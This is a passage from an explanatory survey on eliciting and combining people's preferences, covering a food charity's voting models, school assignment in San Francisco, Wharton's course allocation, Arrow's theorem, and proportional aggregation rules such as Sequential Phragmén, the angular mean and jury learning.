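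The clients who eat the food had no models. Lee and colleagues say this was because clients generally don't know where a pantry's food comes from, so they would find it hard to judge the effects on donors and drivers, and because the charity had no contact details for clients. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for the clients instead. Delgado and colleagues are wary of such stand-ins because members of a group differ and someone who works with them may not know what they would say.

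The 2017 study provides some evidence for that worry. Its interviewers simply approached clients at a pantry. All five clients thought it fairest to favour organisations in greater need, and one proposed letting people vote on which features should count as need. Three of the five staff members from recipient organisations had refused to rank those features. Five clients of one pantry can't speak for all clients, but they were able to answer the question. Lee and colleagues say they would include clients in a later version and teach them something about how the service works.

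They worry less about people answering tactically, arguing that each model votes on too many unpredictable donations for anyone to steer the outcome. That is convincing for a volunteer or a donor. But a recipient organisation has the same size and neighbourhood in every decision, so it could help itself each time by favouring organisations like its own. With about three votes in a hundred, it would gain little unless similar organisations did the same.

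The groups in this trial also agreed on many things, including that poorer areas should come first. Lee and colleagues leave open how the method would work among sharply divided groups, and suggest that such groups might need public discussion as well as a vote.

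## What deployed systems for school places and university courses show

Participants in the food trial worked out their priorities in paid sessions, with researchers there to help. Parents applying for a school place usually do this alone and unpaid, and their answers affect where their own child goes. Some school districts and universities have collected such answers every year for more than a decade, so their experience shows how preference languages work when people depend on the result.

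### How a list becomes a school place

San Francisco's public school district introduced ranked lists and a matching algorithm in 2011. Parents of children starting school rank as many schools as they like. Each school gives priority first to siblings of current pupils and then to children from the areas with the lowest test scores, and a lottery breaks ties. The algorithm, a variant of *top trading cycles*, links each child to the first school on her list that still has room, and each school to the remaining child with the highest priority there. Suppose Maya's favourite is Hill School, where Leo has the highest priority, and Leo's favourite is Valley School, where Maya has the highest priority. The links form a loop, so Maya gets Hill, Leo gets Valley, and the algorithm starts again with the remaining children.

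As Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) explain in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, theorists have proved that families can't gain by misstating their preferences under this method. Neighbouring Oakland also matches children to schools from ranked lists, but families there can list at most six schools, which weakens the guarantee. A family whose six favourites are all very popular may do better to replace one with a school that is easier to get into.

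### What a ranking hides

Robertson and colleagues interviewed 23 parents, 13 in San Francisco and 10 in Oakland, and four people in Oakland who help families enrol. Most families want a good school close to home. In wealthy areas the nearest school is often well funded, so parents there can concentrate on academic quality. Elsewhere, parents often have to choose between a better-funded school and a closer one, and their ranking doesn't show what they gave up.

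Some parents had concerns about transport or safety that they could not express in a list of schools. One San Francisco parent had no car and a child with special needs. A district counsellor suggested a school three blocks uphill, but the parent could not imagine getting the child there in the rain. An Oakland mother said she could hardly recognise her son after the way his first-grade teacher had treated him. A parent who found every school unacceptable could not show this on the list either, because her first choice would look the same as that of a parent who loved the school.

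This makes it hard to judge from the lists how well the system works. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications in San Francisco in 2017. About 15% of the children had priority because they lived in an area with low test scores.

| | Children with area priority | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Schools ranked, on average | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Got their first choice | 96% | 58% |
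| Third-graders who met the English standard at the school where they enrolled | 45.0% | 57.2% |

Children in the priority group got their first choice far more often than other children, but they enrolled in schools with lower test scores. Test scores are only a rough sign of what a school offers, and some families may have preferred a nearby school or one with more pupils from a similar background. Others may have ruled out higher-scoring schools because they couldn't get there. The lists look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Robertson and colleagues warn that a district may assume families haven't heard of the better schools and send them information when they need transport.

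### The work of writing a list

San Francisco has 72 elementary school programmes. One parent compared touring the schools to a full-time job. Parents often called tours the most useful way to learn about a school, but those who couldn't take time off work or find childcare had to miss them. Schools with more money tended to have more detailed websites. Until recently, parents also had to hand in their list at the district's enrolment office by a deadline, and those who missed it had fewer places to choose from.

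Some parents in Oakland, especially those who were new to the district or had little formal education, didn't know they could apply to several schools. One single mother took a week-long class on how to apply and what to look for. It helped her find schools that suited her child, but many parents don't have time for a class that long.

Families without area priority listed about twice as many schools as those with it, and white families listed the most, 16.5 on average. Robertson and colleagues suggest that advantaged families may behave more strategically. A family may also list more schools because it has a poor chance at popular ones and needs more fallbacks than a family almost certain to get its first choice. The difference in list length therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from a lack of time for research.

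None of the San Francisco parents felt they clearly understood the algorithm, and one said it might as well be bingo. Other parents had told one of them to list as many schools as possible, or to list only two for a better chance at those. The second piece of advice is wrong, because leaving schools off the list doesn't improve a child's chances at the others and can leave her without a place at any school her parents chose. Another parent relied on parents on Facebook, knowing they were biased, because biased information seemed better than none.

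Hearsay can lead many families to prefer the same few schools. Robertson and Salehi (2020) report in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* that white, well-off parents in San Francisco described a strong preference among their peers for a handful of schools reputed to be the best, often ones with more white, well-off pupils. Many parents who had struggled to write a list later defended it firmly as the best reflection of their child's interests. So a preference formed in a hurry, partly from what neighbours say, may be hard to change.

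The San Francisco interviews probably understate the burden. The researchers found these parents through online parenting groups, and in all 12 households that gave details, at least one parent had a university degree. In Oakland, they sought out parents with low incomes or limited English. Several of the problems came up in both cities, so education alone doesn't make the task easy.

### When every family gets its first choice

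The district had hoped that choice would reduce segregation, but in 2018 its Board of Education found that segregation had increased since 2011 and voted to redesign the system. Robertson and Salehi add that the schools would have remained heavily segregated by race and income even if every child had got their first choice.

To see why, suppose Hill and Valley have 100 places each. Of 100 well-off families, 90 rank Hill first and 10 rank Valley first. Among 100 poorer families, the numbers are reversed. Every child can have her first choice, but 90% of each school's pupils then come from one group. Giving the poorer children priority at Hill would change nothing, because nobody is competing for a place.

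Some of these families might prefer a mixed school, and several of the parents interviewed looked for diversity, but families can't use a ranked list to make their choice depend on what others choose. Many parents supported integration in principle while trying to get the best available school for their own child. One Oakland parent asked why it should be acceptable to send their child to a school that other parents reject.

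### Shorter menus, personal help and shared goals

Robertson and colleagues suggest giving each family a short menu of schools instead of every school in the city. Comparing 72 programmes favours parents who have time for research. A menu of one school would remove that advantage but leave families no choice. The district could also use the menus to mix pupils from different groups. If Hill were on the menu of half the families in each group and Valley on the menu of the other half, both schools would have a mixed intake.

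Families would still need help deciding what to look for. The researchers recommend individual support from people parents already trust. This is expensive, which makes the format somewhat less appealing to districts, since they adopted it partly because it can handle thousands of families cheaply.

For the collective problem, Robertson and colleagues propose that residents discuss what the system should achieve and accept that some children will not get their first choice as a result. People tend to accept an unfavourable decision more readily if they had a say in it. Robertson and colleagues also warn that a process that feels fair can make an unfair result look legitimate.

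A district could then raise the priority of whichever groups are least represented at a school and lower it again as more of them enrol. This would help where children apply and are turned away, but it would have no effect in the example of Hill and Valley. More drastically, a computer could search for the assignment that best balances families' lists against a target mix of pupils at each school. That could overcome segregated preferences, but a child might lose a place to someone with lower priority.

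Robertson and Salehi object more broadly that ranking a fixed set of schools is not real participation, because families have no say in what those schools should be like. For example, an advisory council of African American parents criticised San Francisco for making children leave their communities to reach a good school. The council wanted strong programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, and protected places there for local children. Families cannot express that demand by ranking existing schools. Dissatisfied families can leave for a private school only if they can afford it.

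Robertson and Salehi would let parents give weights to features such as distance or language programmes, comment on the order of priorities, and take part in public discussion. They acknowledge that many families have little time for this after listing their preferred schools, so they recommend short meetings and help with transport and childcare. They also want families to have tools like those that officials already use. In 2014, for example, a doctoral student named Matt Kasman showed officials simulations of a proposal to put local children ahead of those from underserved areas. In the simulations, the change made access less equal, and the officials rejected it.

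The objection shows that a ranking shouldn't be the only way for families to influence a district, but it doesn't show that rankings are useless. A district that builds better schools still has to decide who gets the places. Robertson and Salehi themselves accept that preferences can be a useful signal, especially when participants have roughly equal power and resources.

### Giving families information and warnings

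Field experiments suggest that fairly cheap help can change what families choose. Hastings and Weinstein (2008) found in *Information, School Choice, and Academic Achievement* that when lower-income families in a North Carolina school choice plan received schools' test scores directly, more of them chose higher-scoring schools, particularly if there was one nearby. Distance therefore remained an obstacle even for families who had the scores.

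In *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues (2022) tested a different kind of help, in which application systems in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut, warned families whose lists of schools were likely to leave them without a place. Many families in Chile stopped looking for schools too early because they overestimated their chances of getting a place. About 22% of the families with risky lists responded to the warning by adding schools, which reduced their risk of getting no place by 58%.

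The effect on the whole group is smaller than these figures may suggest. If 100 families each have a 50% risk of not getting a place and 22 reduce it to 21%, about six more children get a place. But a warning takes seconds to read, and it shows parents when more research is worth their time. It can't help a family that has no other acceptable school to add.

### The case for keeping choice

Without school choice, a child's address usually determines her school, so segregated neighbourhoods produce segregated schools. Many of the parents Robertson and colleagues interviewed had used the choice system to get a school they preferred to their local one, though they admitted that others in their community had not been able to. For a family that can't move house, choice may be the only way out of a school that is failing its child.

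A district can also keep ranked lists and change the rules around them. Since 2019, Lo, Mentzer and colleagues have worked with San Francisco to compare possible policies. They used past applications to estimate how families choose schools, then simulated where children would go under each policy. *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026) quotes their results. In the simulations, restricting families to zones and reserving some places for particular groups kept children near home and put fewer minority pupils in high-poverty schools. Citywide choice could reduce segregation further if the district reserved places and gave priority by distance, but families would find it harder to predict where their child would go.

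No policy was best on every goal. The simulations assume that families would choose schools much as they did before, which may not be true once a district changes the rules. Still, the simulations suggest that San Francisco's poor results came partly from its particular rules and that citywide lists need not lead to so much segregation.

### San Francisco's redesign in 2026

The redesign has taken longer than planned. KALW's *San Francisco School Board Votes To Change Elementary School Assignment Policy* (2020) reports that in December 2020 the Board approved a system in which parents could apply only to schools in their own zone. This system was close to the short menus that Robertson and colleagues recommend, but it never started. The Frisc's *SFUSD replacement for stressful school lottery delayed again* attributes the delays first to the pandemic and then to a school-closure plan that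 the district later shelved. SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) announced that citywide choice would continue for the 2026–27 school year.

On 13 October 2026, the Board voted 5–2 for a different plan. According to SFUSD (2026), every family would have a guaranteed place at an elementary school near home and could still apply to citywide programmes, such as language programmes. The Board will hold a final vote on 13 April 2027, and the new system will start with children who enrol for 2028–29. Until then, families still rank schools across the city.

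Maxwell (2026), in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*, describes the alternative that the Board rejected, which also guaranteed a local place but let families apply to any other school with room. In a district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72% said this alternative would meet their needs, compared with 48% for the plan the Board chose. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth said both plans would meet their needs. As with approval ballots, the answers don't show how strongly people preferred one plan to the other. If the respondents were mainly parents with time to follow school policy, they may also have been the ones who gain most from choice.

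Board members who supported the change argued that choice helps families who have time and resources find stronger schools, while schools in poorer areas lose pupils and funding. Some parents feared that fewer options would hurt lower-income families and those in the south-east of the city. KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026) reports that Superintendent Maria Su considered the change necessary to improve schools across the city, although citywide choice had broad support among parents.

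The plan removes most of the burden, because a family that accepts its local school doesn't have to rank anything. But families also lose most of their ability to express preferences. The plan's effect on segregation will depend on where the district draws the boundaries and whether it improves the weaker schools, and the district hasn't settled either question.

### Scoring courses at Wharton

Choosing university courses is harder in one respect, since a student wants a good combination and not just one good option. In 2013 the Wharton School, a business school at the University of Pennsylvania, adopted a system called Course Match. Students give each course a value of up to 100. They can also enter an adjustment for any pair of courses, which the system adds if they get both:

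score of a timetable = sum of its course values + sum of its pair adjustments

Suppose a student values two accounting courses at 50 and 40 but needs only one. Without an adjustment, the pair is worth 90. An adjustment of −40 makes it worth 50, the same as the better course alone, and −90 makes it worth nothing. A positive adjustment raises the value of a pair that is more useful together.

Course Match gives every student a nearly equal budget of artificial money. It then looks for course prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats, and buys each student the highest-scoring timetable she can afford. In Wharton's earlier system, students bid points for courses in an auction and had to guess how much others would bid. With Course Match, they only have to describe accurately what they want.

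*Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016) describes a 2011 experiment, run before Wharton switched systems, that tested whether students could report their preferences accurately enough. It involved 132 business students and 25 real courses, which could form roughly 50,000 timetables. Students used both systems and had ten minutes to enter their values in the new one. They then saw up to 19 pairs of timetables and picked the one they preferred from each. If a student picked the timetable that scored lower on the values she had entered, her choice contradicted those values.

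| Comparisons | Number | Values contradicted the choice |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,661 | 15.6% |
| Student had more than a slight preference | 1,400 | 12.4% |
| Student had a strong preference | 735 | 7.9% |

About three quarters of the students contradicted their reported values at least once, but most of the errors were small. The two timetables' scores typically differed by 38 points, roughly a third of the value of a favourite course. The preferred timetable scored over 100 points lower than the alternative in only 2.4% of all comparisons.

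Some contradictions probably came from mistakes in the direct choices rather than in the values. The first and last questions both asked students to compare the timetables they had received from the two systems, with left and right swapped. Of the 115 students who had received two different timetables, 17 changed their answer. An 8% chance of a slip on each answer would produce about that many changes. If students slipped equally often on the other pairs, even perfectly accurate values would contradict about 8% of their choices. By this rough estimate, mistakes in the values account for only about half the contradictions.

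### Where the values went wrong

Students were better at ordering courses than at saying how much better one was than another. If one timetable contains a student's first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth favourites and another contains her second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth, the order alone puts the first timetable ahead. But if the choice is between her first, second, eighth, ninth and tenth favourites and her third to seventh, the result depends on the numbers she gave the courses. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more common in comparisons that depended on the numbers. The timetables' scores were often closer together in these comparisons, but the difference was still 15 points after Budish and Kessler allowed for that.

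Students rarely used the richer part of the language. They could adjust 300 pairs of courses, but the average student adjusted about one and the median student none. Adjustments that affected a comparison did not make contradictions more likely. Perhaps most students saw few links between courses, or found the links too much trouble to enter. A student who wants at most one of five similar courses has to adjust ten pairs to say so.

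Students had no way to express some preferences on the form. Wharton staff had suggested that students might like classes every day from Monday to Thursday, or no long gaps between classes. Contradictions were about six points more common when the lower-scoring timetable had one of these advantages and the higher-scoring one did not, though the evidence is weak. Wharton considered letting students adjust larger groups of courses but decided this would be too complicated.

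### Whether students still did better

Budish and Kessler also used the direct choices to compare the two systems. A student envied another if she preferred that student's timetable to her own.

| | New system did better | Auction did better |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own timetable, by direct choice | 56 | 42 |
| Student's own timetable, by reported values | 79 | 35 |
| Less envy, by direct choice | 40 | 23 |
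| Less envy, by reported values | 35 | 4 |

The remaining students saw no difference or gave inconsistent answers. The new system did better each time, but its lead of 56 to 42 could be due to chance. The evidence that it reduced envy is stronger. More students preferred the new system in six of the eight sessions, and the other two were tied.

The advantage was much larger when measured by the reported values, so errors in those values seem to have reduced the benefit to students. But the reported values also overstate the advantage. If a student enters 90 for a course that is worth 60 to her, the computer is more likely to buy it, and her timetable then looks better than it is. Budish and Kessler therefore treat these results as an upper limit on what more accurate answers could achieve. They also note that nothing was at stake for the students, who might have taken more care over a real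 timetable.

After Wharton introduced the system, the share of students satisfied with their timetable rose from 45% in the last year of the auction to 64%, and the share who thought the system fair rose from 28% to 65%. In the autumn term, the share who got none of the 20 most popular courses fell from 32% to 13%. These figures compare different students in different years, so other changes may have contributed. Because of the laboratory results, Wharton also gave students extensive training, especially in judging how much more they wanted one course than another. It showed them more of their top-scoring timetables so that they could notice mistakes. It also published the course prices, because students in the experiment had found the system opaque.

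### Repairing the values with a few comparisons

*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) proposes correcting the remaining errors with simple questions. Students fill in the same form as before. A computer fits a separate model to each student's answers, and she then chooses between pairs of timetables. As in the survey on critical care beds, each question depends on her earlier answers.

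The computer builds a ranking of a few timetables by having the student compare two at a time. The student compares each new timetable with the one in the middle of the ranking, then with the one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until its place is found. Ranking five timetables takes at most eight answers and settles all ten pairs. Each answer tends to settle more pairs as the ranking grows.

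With ten questions per student, average utility rose by 7–11% and the utility of the worst-off student by 17–29%, and even one question helped. But these gains come from simulated students with known preferences, whose reporting mistakes the researchers based on Budish and Kessler's data. Real students may answer inconsistently when two options are close, as the repeated question in the laboratory showed, and may not answer ten extra questions with care. In the laboratory, students preferred another timetable in 16% of comparisons, which Soumalias and colleagues wrongly describe as 16% of students. None of this invalidates the method, but only a trial with real students could show how large the gains are.

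### Rich languages and unequal support

The two cases differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Wharton's students are highly educated adults choosing courses for themselves, while San Francisco's parents range from graduates to people who have never dealt with an American school. But in both places, many people expressed far less than the preference language allowed. At Wharton, the median student adjusted no pairs of courses. In San Francisco, families with area priority ranked about five of the 72 programmes.

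How much it matters that people leave parts blank depends on what the system assumes about those parts. If a Wharton student enters no adjustments, the system values a schedule by adding up her values for the individual courses, which seems to be close enough for most students. A parent who leaves out a school cannot get a place there in that round, even if she would have loved it. A guaranteed local place makes a short list less risky, and a warning about poor chances directs more effort to the families who need it. Both measures protect people who say little and still let others say more.

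Optional questions could widen the gap between participants. In the design by Soumalias and colleagues, students can answer as many comparisons as they like, and each answer usually makes the model of their preferences more accurate. Students with jobs or children may skip these questions, so average utility could rise while those with the least time fall further behind. Even in Wharton's laboratory, where everyone had the same ten minutes, students with above-average grades made slightly fewer errors, although this could be due to chance. A university that adopts the method could check who answers the extra questions and set aside time for everyone to do them.

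Wharton also gave its students nearly equal budgets, so they could compete for courses on similar terms. San Francisco's families do not start out equal in this way, because a distant school is harder to reach for a parent without a car, however accurately she ranks it. After assigning places, a district could use Budish and Kessler's method to look for this difference. It could show parents their child's school next to a higher-scoring one and ask which they would choose, then ask again supposing a school bus stopped near their home. If parents changed their answer, the district would learn that they needed transport, which it could not tell from their ranking.

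## Aggregation methods that show decision-makers where people disagree

Schools and universities can offer different people different places, but some decisions must be the same for everyone. The decision-maker then needs a rule for combining conflicting answers, and the results of some rules show little of the conflict.

Suppose ten participants help a charity decide where to send food. Six give need a weight of 0.9 and a short distance a weight of 0.1, and the other four do the reverse. The average weight on need is 0.58, which matches neither group's view.

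| | Need | Short distance | Utility for each of the six | Utility for each of the four | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 12 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 8 |
| Z | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 10 |

X has the highest total utility and the most Borda points. But it leaves four people with a utility of only 0.1, so a rule that protects the worst-off person picks Z. A *proportional* rule gives each group a share of the decisions that matches its size. If the same choice comes up on ten evenings, this rule sends food to X six times and to Y four times.

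| Over ten evenings | Average utility for the six | Average utility for the four |
|---|---|---|
| X every time | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Z every time | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| X six times, Y four times | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Averaging the weights can never select Z, the compromise. If need has a weight of w and distance has 1 − w, X scores w and Y scores 1 − w, so at least one of them always scores 0.5 or more, which beats Z's 0.45. A charity that scores everything with one common set of weights has therefore ruled out Z, perhaps without noticing.

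To choose a rule, the charity has to decide whether it wants the most benefit overall, a minimum for everyone or a fair share of influence for each group. That is a value judgement, just as the participants' weights are, so more arithmetic won't settle it.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the choice of rule always involves giving something up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists four conditions that a rule for combining preferences might be expected to meet:

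- It works whatever coherent preferences people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that the result must be a proper ranking with no cycles. No rule meets all these conditions except in very simple cases, such as a choice between two options.

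The Borda rule breaks the last condition on the list. If only X and Y are open, X wins by six points to four. Suppose a third organisation, W, also opens, with a need score of 0 and a distance score of 0.5. All ten participants rank W below Y, but the four who care about distance rank it above X. Y now has 14 points, X has 12 and W has 4. The food goes to Y because W is open, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. This could happen often at a charity whose list of open organisations changes every evening.

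Deciding each pair of options by majority vote avoids that problem but can produce a cycle. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

Adding up utilities avoids both problems because it uses more information than rankings contain. But it needs numbers that people find hard to give, and it assumes that a utility of 0.9 means the same for everyone. Arrow's theorem means that a decision-maker can't find a rule without drawbacks and has to choose which ones to accept. Some rules are still worse than others, since most people would rather put up with an occasional W than with a dictator.

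### Borda and errors in predicted votes

The food charity's system used a computer's predictions of people's rankings as votes, an approach called *virtual democracy*. Since some predictions will be wrong, *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) looked for a voting rule that usually gives the same result with the predicted rankings as with the true ones.

They assume that errors follow the *Mallows model*, in which a predicted ranking becomes less likely with every pair of options it puts in the wrong order:

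P(predicted ranking) is proportional to φᵈ

Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, and φ is between 0 and 1, with a larger φ meaning more errors. With three options and φ = 0.5, the computer predicts the true ranking 38% of the time and its reverse 5% of the time.

Kahng and colleagues proved that the Borda rule is robust to such errors. If two options have average scores that differ enough under the true rankings, the probability that errors swap them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, where the true rankings came from one common pattern, no pair swapped at φ = 0.3 or below. With more errors, swaps mainly affected options with similar scores.

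They also proved that rules based on two-way majorities can fail even when the majorities are large. Suppose, for example, that 55 people rank the options A-B-C and 45 rank them B-C-A, so A beats B by 55 to 45. With φ = 0.5, the computer wrongly puts B above A for a third of the first group. It makes the opposite mistake for only 24% of the second group, because A and B are further apart in those people's rankings. On average, the predicted votes favour B by about 53 to 47. With thousands of voters in the same proportions, B would almost certainly win the predicted two-way vote instead of A.

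The Borda rule picks B with both the true and the predicted rankings, even though 55 of the 100 people prefer A to B. Its robustness to prediction errors therefore doesn't show that it picks the right option.

The failure of majority rules is also a worst-case result. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) reports simulated elections in which voters' rankings varied around a common ranking. Plurality gave the least robust results. Borda and Copeland gave the most robust, even though Copeland relies on majority votes between pairs of candidates.

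The theorem for Borda depends on voters' errors being random and independent. If the models leave out a feature that many participants care about, the predictions for all of those participants will be wrong in the same direction, and adding voters won't correct the error. The food charity's 23 models also had unequal votes, so their random errors would cancel out only about as well as those of twelve equal voters.

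### Giving smaller groups their share

The Borda rule would send food to X on all ten evenings. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, describe the general problem that if the most popular option always wins, 51% of voters who agree every time will decide everything. They study rules designed so that a group with α% of the voters, if its members always agree, gets its way in about α% of the decisions.

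One of these rules, *Sequential Phragmén*, charges people for getting what they want. Each delivery costs one unit, which its supporters share equally. Every evening, the charity picks the option whose supporters would have paid the least per person, counting earlier evenings:

1. On the first evening, X would cost each of its six supporters 1/6 and Y would cost each of its four supporters 1/4, so X gets the food.
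2. On the second evening, X's supporters would have paid 2/6 each in total, which is more than 1/4, so Y gets it.
3. After ten evenings, X has had six deliveries, Y has had four, and everyone has paid one unit.

Chandak and colleagues tested proportional rules on the Moral Machine, a very large online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. They trained one model for each of 197 countries, treated each country as a voter, and generated 100 decisions on which the countries were likely to disagree. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of answers from every country. In 84% of the decisions, this single model chose the option with the most support. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly and did more for the least satisfied quarter of countries.

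Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's answers to their kidney survey to fit one model. Pooling answers this way is itself a form of aggregation, and it can work much like majority voting.

Chandak and colleagues also used ballots from elections in Colorado and in Shasta County, California, where each voter had decided on many offices and ballot measures at once. On these ballots, one proportional rule gave more equal results than the usual count, with almost no loss in average satisfaction.

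Taking turns is less suitable for allocating kidneys than bread, because two patients with identical features could get different priority depending on which group's turn it was. A fixed set of weights avoids this problem. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) asked in *The End Justifies the Mean* whether fixed weights can also be proportional.

Their answer, the *angular mean*, treats each person's weights as an arrow and finds the direction with the smallest total squared angle to all the arrows. They proved that, in the long run, the resulting ranking agrees with a group that makes up a share α of the participants on at least a share α of all pairs of options. The proof assumes that options vary equally in every direction, so that no combination of features is more common than another.

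The angular mean makes the most difference when people disagree about whether a feature should count for or against an option. Suppose six participants want only to favour large organisations and four want only to favour small ones. Averaging gives large size a weight of 0.2, so a larger organisation always beats a smaller one. If the only other feature on the list is storage space, the angular mean gives large size a weight of about 0.31 and storage space a weight of about 0.95. The six then agree with 60% of the comparisons and the four with 40%. Nobody asked for storage space to count, and a weight of −0.95 would have produced the same levels of agreement. Storage space in effect serves as a lottery between the two groups, which the charity might find hard to explain to an organisation that loses out because it has little storage space.

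The guarantee can also be too easy to meet. Under the same assumption about options, the six and the four participants in the opening example agree on about 57% of pairs, mostly because one option is clearly better. The charity could therefore use only the six people's weights and still match the four's preferences on more than the 40% of pairs they are entitled to, while overruling them every time the groups disagree.

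Baharav and colleagues compared the rules using weights from the food charity's trial and from a survey of 404 people about kidneys. They then repeated this with only the two features on which people's weights differed most. Dividing their scores by the number of participants gives the share of comparisons on which the group's ranking agreed with its least-served member.

| | Food, all features | Food, two features | Kidneys, all features | Kidneys, two features |
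|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weights | 58% | 10% | 33% | Under 0.1% |
| Angular mean | 58% | 15% | 33% | 0.8% |
| Borda rule | 58% | 9% | 33% | 3% |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 58% | 30% | 33% | 19% |

Proportional Sequential Borda fills the ranking one place at a time. It gives each place to the option with the highest Borda score, then reduces the influence of the people who contributed most to that score.

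With all the features included, the choice of rule hardly mattered, because most participants' weights were fairly similar. However, one person in the kidney survey disagreed with the result in about two thirds of comparisons under every rule. With two features, the rules differed greatly, but even the angular mean left someone in the kidney survey disagreeing with the result in more than 99% of comparisons. That still counts as proportional, since one person in 404 is entitled to agree with the result in only a quarter of one per cent of comparisons. A decision-maker can therefore check how far apart people's weights are first, and consider which rule to use only if they differ sharply.

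### Choosing whose judgement counts

In *jury learning*, the decision-maker chooses whose predicted judgements should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *Jury Learning* for moderating online comments. They used an existing set of 107,620 comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Two people rating the same comment disagreed 36% of the time about whether it was toxic at all. A standard classifier learns one answer for each comment and so tends to follow the largest group of raters.

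Jury learning works as follows:

1. A computer learns to predict how each of the 17,280 raters would judge a new comment. It uses the text, the person's earlier ratings, and details such as gender, race and political affiliation.
2. The decision-maker describes who should fill the seats on a jury, usually twelve. For a comment about women's rights, for example, it might reserve eight seats for women.
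3. The computer randomly draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict.
4. The screen shows how the verdict varied between juries, how each juror voted, and the smallest change to the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

For example, suppose six jurors come from a group whose members rate a comment 1.4 on average, and six from a group whose members rate it 0.4. The jury's average is 0.9, just below the threshold of 1 for labelling a comment toxic. Moving two seats from the second group to the first raises the average to 1.07 and reverses the verdict, so a moderator can see that the verdict depends on how two seats are assigned.

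Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of them. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the original raters. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. Raters disagreed more often about the affected comments (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%).

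The moderators' choice of jurors may not explain all of that change. The standard classifier was also less accurate, even at predicting the average rating of an ordinary group of raters. Isolating the effect of the jury's make-up would require comparing the moderators' juries with a jury that resembled the original raters, using the same model for both.

Filling seats by group also encourages a decision-maker to treat people as samples of their group, as if any Black woman could speak for all the others. Inferring an individual's views from facts about their group is called the *ecological fallacy*. In Gordon and colleagues' own results, the average error in predicting a person's rating on the five-point scale was 0.90 when the model had no information about the rater, 0.81 when it had the rater's groups, and 0.61 when it also had information about the individual, so group membership accounted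 for less than a third of the improvement.

For this reason, the system models individuals and shows how each juror compares with the rest of the group. It does not fill a seat if too few raters fit the description. This prevents one or two people from standing in for many, but it also excludes the rarest combinations of identities until someone collects more data.

A decision-maker could also choose a jury to get the verdict it wants, or blame the jury for an unpopular decision. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's make-up and argue that the organisation remains responsible for what its classifier does. Another safeguard would be to let stakeholders decide how to divide the seats, as the food charity's participants did with votes.

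### Asking people about the goal

Many people who divided snacks or chores with Spliddit wanted an even division but could only enter points for themselves. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, propose letting people's answers also shape what the algorithm tries to achieve. In their main example, each person reports how much she values the items and how much she minds inequality. The algorithm then maximises the total of

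v = u − α × shortfall − β × lead

where u is the person's ordinary utility. The shortfall is how far others are ahead of her, averaged over everyone else, and the lead is how far she is ahead of them. She chooses α and β.

Suppose a pantry would get a utility of 1 from a whole delivery of bread and a shelter would get 0.9. Maximising ordinary utility gives everything to the pantry, for a total of 1. If both set α and β to 0.1, that division loses 0.1 for the pantry's lead and 0.1 for the shelter's shortfall, which leaves 0.8. If the pantry gets 47% of the bread and the shelter 53%, each has a utility of about 0.47. With no inequality to subtract, the total is about 0.95, so the algorithm splits the bread.

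Total ordinary utility falls by only 5%, but the pantry loses more than half of what it would have had. Shirali and colleagues prove that a similar pattern can occur in larger groups. The relative loss in total utility grows at most in proportion to how much people mind inequality, regardless of group size. But in the worst case, one person in a group of n can end up with about 1/n of her former utility.

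The approach also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the shelter valued the bread at only 0.6, the pantry would get all of it with the settings above, but the shelter could get a share by reporting an α of 0.2 instead of 0.1. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to encourage honest answers, but their results are theorems, and they did not test the questions on people. Participants who struggle to give weights for need and distance would probably also struggle to choose between 0.1 and 0.2 for envy. The researchers suggest estimating these numbers from partial rankings when people can't state them.

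The method lets people disagree about the goal, but the total doesn't show that they do. A decision-maker would have to look at the individual values of α and β to tell whether everyone minds inequality a little or half the participants mind it a lot.

### From free text to a few statements

People may also disagree about something that isn't on any list of features. Language models can bring out such points in interviews, but a decision-maker can't read a thousand interviews. Some methods therefore reduce many opinions to a few statements while trying to keep the differences between groups.

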